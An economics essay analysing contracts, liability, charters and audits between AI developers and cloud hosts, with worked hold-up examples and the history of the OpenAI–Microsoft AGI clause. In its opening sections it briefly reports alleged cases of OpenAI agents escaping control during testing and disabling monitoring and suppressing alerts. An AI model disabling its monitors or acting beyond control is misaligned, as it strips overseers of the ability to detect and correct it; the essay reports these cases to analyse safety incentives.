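California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. He calls OpenAI a public nuisance and asks the court to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused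 to give investigators the details.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports.

### Liability and reputation

If the companies always had to pay outsiders for the full harm, their own optimum would match society's. Half shares with human capital would then achieve 75 per cent of society's optimum instead of 37.5 per cent. Liability can therefore remove the externality, but not the hold-up problem between the companies.

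Courts rarely make companies pay for every harm, so deterrence depends on what a company must pay when it is held responsible. Suppose a company saves 10 by skipping a safeguard, which causes expected harm of 30, and courts hold it responsible half the time. If it must pay for the harm, its expected payment is 15, so it keeps the safeguard. If it must give up only the 10 it saved, its expected payment is 5, so it still gains by skipping the safeguard. Making companies surrender their profits, as California wants, would therefore deter less than full compensation when the harm is large. Even full compensation fails to deter if the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

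Liability may also lead a developer to publish less if it expects its reports to be used as evidence against it. Bonta's complaint, for example, cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

Reputation helps when customers can judge quality. Hart and colleagues show that a private owner has the right incentives if informed customers can choose among competing suppliers, because each drop in quality lowers the price they will pay. A business can compare the speed and price of AI models, but it can't easily see how well a host guards the weights. It may also keep buying a model that harms only other people.

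### Charters and Hart's view of OpenAI

A public-benefit charter is meant to make a company care about outsiders directly. In the first example, before any hold-up, a company that gave outsiders' gains half the weight of its own would aim to invest 1.5, or 75 per cent of society's optimum, instead of 1. Besley and Ghatak's result also gives a reason to put such a company in control, since it values safety more than an ordinary company does.

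OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When it planned to transfer control to a for-profit public benefit corporation, Hart joined more than 30 people in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. In their April 2025 letter, *Not for Private Gain*, Hedley, Gandhi, Whitmer and colleagues (2025) argued that the nonprofit's directors had a duty to the public that the attorneys general could enforce. The new company's directors would have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders could sue them over how they did so.

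Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* quotes a short statement Hart added: "The proposed governance change is dangerous and should be resisted." According to Encode AI (2025), Hart was also among more than 100 people and groups who signed another open letter in August, which asked OpenAI to be more transparent about the restructuring.

The April letter makes a legal argument, but part of it resembles Hart's distinction between control and a claim on profits. Hedley and colleagues argue that no sale price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control. It might own very valuable shares and still be unable to decide when a model was safe to release. They ask whether Microsoft would have the same rights to AGI as to OpenAI's existing models, but neither the letter nor Hart's statement discusses how a developer and a cloud host should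 divide ownership of the weights.

OpenAI later revised its plan so that the nonprofit could still appoint and remove the company's directors. According to Fortune (2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried thinks the nonprofit's directors aren't really any more constrained than the ones who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. But Altman chose the current board, and nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. The Fletcher School reports that OpenAI has removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, although Fried considers this less significant than it may appear.

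Hart and the economist Luigi Zingales, who also signed the April letter, have a theory that market pressure gradually erodes a company's social purpose, which they call "amoral drift". *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted, since the nonprofit board had to take Altman back. Fried and co-author Reiter warn of the opposite risk, that directors bound to a mission may sacrifice investors' interests. Governance Intelligence reports that Fried and Reiter see a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" between such directors and investors at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

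Even a charter that works applies only to the company that adopts it. When safety depends on the weakest defence, a developer that cares about outsiders gains nothing by protecting its copy of the weights better than the host protects the other copy. To get the host to protect its copy better, the developer must also be willing to pay it for some of the benefit to outsiders.

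## Could the parties write safety into the contract instead?

A developer that wants to pay its host for better security has to be able to tell whether security improved. In Hart's theory, ownership matters only for work that a contract can't cover. If an auditor could verify all the safety work, the two companies could write the first-best amounts into a contract, set a penalty for falling short, and divide ownership of the weights however they liked.

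### What an auditor can check

Most kinds of safety work leave some record that an outsider can inspect, but the record rarely shows whether the work was any good.

| Safety work | What an auditor can verify | What is hard to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Who is able to copy the weights | Whether anyone reads the access logs carefully |
| Certified hardware | The machine's signed report of its own setup | How closely staff watch visitors and repairers |
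| Tests before release | Which tests the developer ran, and the scores | Whether they looked for the right dangers |
| Safety research | Hours, computing power and publications | Whether the ideas are any good |
| Watching for attacks | Staff on duty and response times in drills | Vigilance between drills |
| Reporting risks | Whether a report arrived on time | Whether it left anything out |

Candour is probably the hardest of these to put in a contract. An auditor can point to a false statement, but to prove that a company kept quiet about a risk, the auditor has to show that someone there knew about it.

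Contracting for the verifiable part of a safety investment can sometimes lead the host to make the unverifiable part too. In the earlier hold-up example, the host wouldn't spend 60 on protections worth 100, because it would get back only 50. Suppose 15 of the 60 goes on certified hardware, which the developer agrees to pay for on delivery. If the hardware is useless without the accompanying staff work, the host now spends 45 of its own money to get 50, so it does the whole project.

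But if the hardware is worth 30 by itself, the host gets 15 just for installing it. The staff work would add the other 70, but the host would get only 35 of that and the work costs 45, so the host installs the hardware and skips the staff work. The contract has then paid for the hardware without solving the hold-up problem.

Contracts can also draw effort away from work that nobody can check. A host that faces a penalty for late paperwork will probably move some of its security engineers onto paperwork.

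### Describing payoffs instead of events

Hart's theory assumes that companies can't describe future events in a contract but can work out what their investments will earn. Maskin and Tirole argue that these assumptions are hard to reconcile in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). A host that can estimate its return on a year of security work must have some idea of the possible payoffs, even if it can't foresee the attacks. The contract can therefore specify payoffs, and the parties can fill in the physical details once they know them.

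One of their footnotes gives a simple case that adapts easily to security. Suppose one protection will be worth 100 and the others nothing, but nobody yet knows which. Under the contract, the host proposes a protection once the threat is clear, and the developer either accepts it and pays 90 or rejects it and pays nothing. The developer accepts the right protection because it gains 10. The host does the work because it earns 90 and the work costs 60.

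This is harder if nobody knows in advance what the right protection will be worth, because somebody has to report the value and may lie about it. Maskin and Tirole's general procedure uses large fines to keep the reports honest. Suppose the price depends on the value, and the developer reports 60 when the true value is 100. If the host challenges the report, the developer must pay the host a fine of, say, 500 and choose between getting the protection free and getting 80 in cash.

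A developer that values the protection at 100 will take it, which proves that it lied. If the value were 60, the developer would take the cash, and the host would owe a third party a fine of 1,000. Both companies can foresee this, so the developer tells the truth and the host never needs to challenge it.

Maskin and Tirole prove that, under fairly general conditions, such a contract does as well as one that describes every event in advance. This result, which they call the irrelevance theorem, requires that the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and it has an exception that matters for vigilance.

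In their example of the exception, a worker's widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks, though nobody cares about the colour. If the parties can foresee the colours, the contract can pay him for blue widgets. If they can't, his pay has to depend on quality, which is partly luck. Careful monitoring may similarly leave traces in a host's logs that nobody thought to mention in the contract. The developer could then reward the host only for results, such as a year without a theft of the weights, which also depend partly on luck.

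The theorem also assumes that both parties end up knowing everything relevant. A developer that can't see how well its host guarded the weights wouldn't know when to challenge the host's account.

### What renegotiation does to these contracts

Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already found that parties' freedom to cancel a contract and write another severely limits what clauses for revising the terms can do. In the simple security contract, the developer can reject the right protection, pay nothing, and then offer to buy it after all. The two companies then bargain over the 100 and the developer pays 50 instead of 90, so a host that expects this won't do the work.

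The fines have the same weakness. A developer caught lying could take the 80 in cash to make the host's challenge appear to have failed. The host would then owe 1,000 to a third party, and both companies would rather split that money between themselves. Since the developer would gain far more from its share of the fine than from the protection, the host can't safely challenge even an obvious lie.

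Hart and Moore's *Foundations of incomplete contracts* (1999) answers Maskin and Tirole with a model that gives incomplete contracts a more rigorous basis. A buyer and a seller could trade any of many widgets, but only one will turn out to be worth trading, and the seller can invest to make a low production cost more likely. If they can commit not to renegotiate, a contract brings investment close to the first best, even when nobody can describe the widgets beforehand. If they can't commit to this, Hart and Moore find that no contract does better than having none.

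Maskin and Tirole doubt that fully rational parties would have to accept renegotiation. The companies could register their contract publicly and add a clause that lets either collect a large penalty by producing evidence of a second, secret contract, which would give each a reason to inform on the other. Hart pointed out that the parties might avoid this by trading through a middleman, and Maskin and Tirole replied that the contract could ban such trades as a punishment.

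They also show that a fine of random size can work if the parties dislike risk, because it can hurt the payer badly while being worth nothing to the recipient. This seems less promising for companies as large as Amazon or Microsoft, which can absorb a lot of risk. The fine would have to be huge before its randomness mattered much.

The two sides disagree less about ownership than about why contracts leave so much out. Maskin and Tirole accept that renegotiation is "both important and pervasive" in practice, and don't expect anyone to use their procedures. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (2002), Maskin calls the ownership literature's insights valuable and objects only to its foundations. In *Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Tirole thinks a theory of complete contracts might one day explain ownership too.

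Hart and Moore's assumption looks more realistic for developers and hosts, because OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in October 2025 and again six months later. The laboratory evidence against Maskin's procedure also supports their assumption.

### An option to buy the weights

Noldeke and Schmidt propose a much simpler contract that still works when the parties can renegotiate. One party owns the asset and invests first. The other sees that investment, makes its own, and can then buy the asset at a price fixed at the start. This option rewards effort that no court could measure, because a court has to check only whether the buyer paid on time.

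Suppose the developer trains the model to behave safely and the host then builds protections into the model file, so all the work stays in the weights. With valuations and costs of 1, as in the earlier examples, the first best is for each to invest 1. The contract lets the host buy the weights for 1.5 after both have invested.

If the developer invests 1, the host can also invest 1, at a cost of 0.5, and pay 1.5 for weights worth 2. The host breaks even, so it has no reason to refuse. The developer spends 0.5 and receives 1.5, for a net gain of 1. If the developer invests any less, the host would lose money by buying at 1.5. The developer would then keep the weights and earn at most 0.5, or 0.75 if the two renegotiated a sale to the host and split the gain from it. The developer therefore invests the full amount. An upfront payment to the host can divide the gains more fairly.

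The combined gain is 1, compared with 0.75 under half shares when all the work stays in the weights. But Noldeke and Schmidt show that the option must stay open until both parties have invested. Otherwise, the host could let it lapse before investing and hold out for a lower price, and the developer would lose its reason to invest fully.

Similar contracts exist in other industries. When Deutsche Bahn and a group led by Mannesmann set up the telecommunications company Arcor in 1997, the railway initially held 50.2 per cent. The Mannesmann group had an option to raise its stake to 74.9 per cent in 1999 at a fixed price. Before then, the railway had to spend 4 to 5 billion marks on a cable network. Noldeke and Schmidt argue that the option gave the railway a reason to build the network well, since the group might not exercise the option if the network was poor.

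A developer would find this harder to accept, because the host would own the weights. It might prefer to sell an option on a working copy and keep the original to build the next model. The host would then pay only if the model seemed safe enough to run. But the developer would lose less if the host declined, since it could still sell the model elsewhere. The fixed price would therefore put less pressure on the developer to make the model safe. A second copy would also compete with the first.

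The host must also be able to judge the developer's work before it pays, but a model with a hidden flaw might pass every inspection and still do harm a year later. Safety work is still needed after the host buys the weights, and the developer in this contract has no reason to do any more once it has been paid.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to make contract terms depend on the arrival of AGI, an event that nobody could define precisely. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording through OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would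 not extend to AGI.

A court would struggle to apply the charter's definition, though it may work as a statement of purpose. People could argue for years about which work counts, how much of it is "most", and what it means to outperform someone. A 2023 agreement used a financial test instead, according to a December 2024 report by The Information that Willison quotes. Under that test, OpenAI would have reached AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

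This was close to what Maskin and Tirole recommend, because it described an unforeseeable technology by its payoff. But it didn't measure what the charter described. A very profitable chatbot could pass, and a highly capable system that OpenAI chose not to sell might appear to fail. The test also depended on what the systems *could* earn, so someone still had to judge that before the money arrived.

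Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). Observers saw this power as a way to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, based on one impressive model.

The hold-up example shows how such a power could affect security work. With a licence worth 40 in a breakdown, the host received 70 and was willing to spend 60. If there is a chance q that the developer will cancel the licence by declaring AGI, the host's expected default payoff is 40(1 − q), and it expects to receive

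50 + 20(1 − q).

That is more than 60 only if q is below one half. A host that thinks a declaration is more likely than not will stop investing, even if the developer never makes one.

The October 2025 agreement added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights, OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and how long Microsoft could use OpenAI's research methods still depended on AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer did, because OpenAI extended them through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

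The panel made a false declaration less likely to succeed, but it didn't make AGI easier to define. The experts would have needed a test, access to secret models, and enough independence to rule on a question worth billions of dollars to both companies. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

Two months later they seem to have given up on the idea. Under the April amendment, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison reads this wording as the end of the clause, as do Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The announcement doesn't mention research methods either, so the panel might still have a role there.

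The companies thus replaced a definition with a number, then the number with a panel, and then most of the panel's role with fixed dates in 2030 and 2032. A court can verify whether a date has passed, but these dates don't depend on how far AI has advanced. Each change came through renegotiation, which fits Hart and Moore's view of contracts. This isn't a clean test of that view, because OpenAI also wanted to sell through other clouds and Microsoft wanted more certainty about its income.

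A clause that depended on a model being "dangerous" would run into the same trouble and, unlike fixed dates, would also discourage candour. If a host could stop paying once the developer reported a dangerous ability, the developer would have a reason to look less hard for one.

### Auditors by the end of the year

The American government has been trying to make more safety work checkable. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on AI that made four commitments but set no deadlines. On December 3, the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

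| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The six companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Of the three main cloud hosts, only Google has made these promises; Amazon and Microsoft have not. An auditor could examine how Anthropic tests Claude without seeing how Amazon guards its copy.

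The controls also seem to be mainly about how models behave. The White House says they are meant to ensure that "models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). That would cover something like the Hugging Face break-in, but it wouldn't obviously cover a host's employee stealing the weights.

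The promises are voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding". Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who doesn't start until summer. According to Stan, the task force has also told companies to report incidents and warned that it won't tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", but this requires candour, which is the hardest thing for an auditor to confirm.

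Even so, audits could help developers and hosts write better contracts. A developer could require its host to meet the same standards and hire the same kind of auditor, instead of drafting its own list of controls. The penalty for failing wouldn't need to be large. In the hold-up example, the host loses only 10 by doing the security work, so any penalty above 20 is enough if an auditor would notice missing work half the time. If the auditor would notice only one time in ten, the penalty must be above 100.

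### Long partnerships

Companies that expect to keep working together can reward effort that both can see but neither can prove. Suppose the host can do the same security project every year, and the developer promises to pay 75 each time, even though it could bargain the price down to 50. The host then earns 15 a year and the developer 25. If the developer breaks its promise, it earns 50 that year, but the host never does the work again.

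The developer should keep its promise if there is at least an even chance each year that the partnership will last another year. This ignores interest, which would raise the required chance a little. No contract needs to describe the work, and the host doesn't need to own any of the weights.

A known end date weakens this arrangement. In the last year the developer has nothing to lose by paying only 50, so the host won't do the work. Both can foresee that, so they have no reason to cooperate the year before either, and so on back to the start. The partnership therefore needs a real chance of renewal. A host that the developer could drop on 90 days' notice has little reason to rely on the developer's promises.

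An unusually valuable year also threatens cooperation. With a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year, the developer's future gains from cooperation are worth 225, more than the 25 it could save by cheating. But if the costs and benefits were ten times larger for a single year, it could save 250 by cheating, more than the 225 it would lose. A breakthrough model could create that temptation, which may be one reason the AGI clause worried Microsoft.

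### A choice of several clouds

Competition among hosts protects the developer more directly. Noldeke and Schmidt cite De Fraja's work on a party that invests before choosing a partner. If many partners compete for that party, its investment isn't specific to any of them, so it invests efficiently and only the later investor has a hold-up problem.

Suppose the developer can spend 60 on safety training that is worth 100 on its host's cloud, and the two later split evenly what they gain by working together. If no other cloud could run the model, the developer would get 50 and wouldn't invest. If it could earn 90 from the same work on a rival's cloud, it would get that 90 plus half of the extra 10, or 95, and would invest. The second case probably describes alignment training fairly well, since the trained behaviour travels with the weights.

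A choice of clouds can weaken the host's position. If the developer could take 90 per cent of the value of the host's protections to a rival host, the original host would get only 5 for work worth 100. The choice therefore encourages the developer's safety work but may discourage hosts from building protections that a developer can take elsewhere.

The developer's threat to leave is also weaker than one would expect from the number of its hosts. Anthropic owes minimum payments to its three large cloud hosts, so moving work from one to another saves it little until those minimums run out. Scarce chips make moving even harder.

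Using several clouds at once also makes theft of the weights more likely. If each copy had an independent 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one of three copies being stolen would be about 5.9 per cent.
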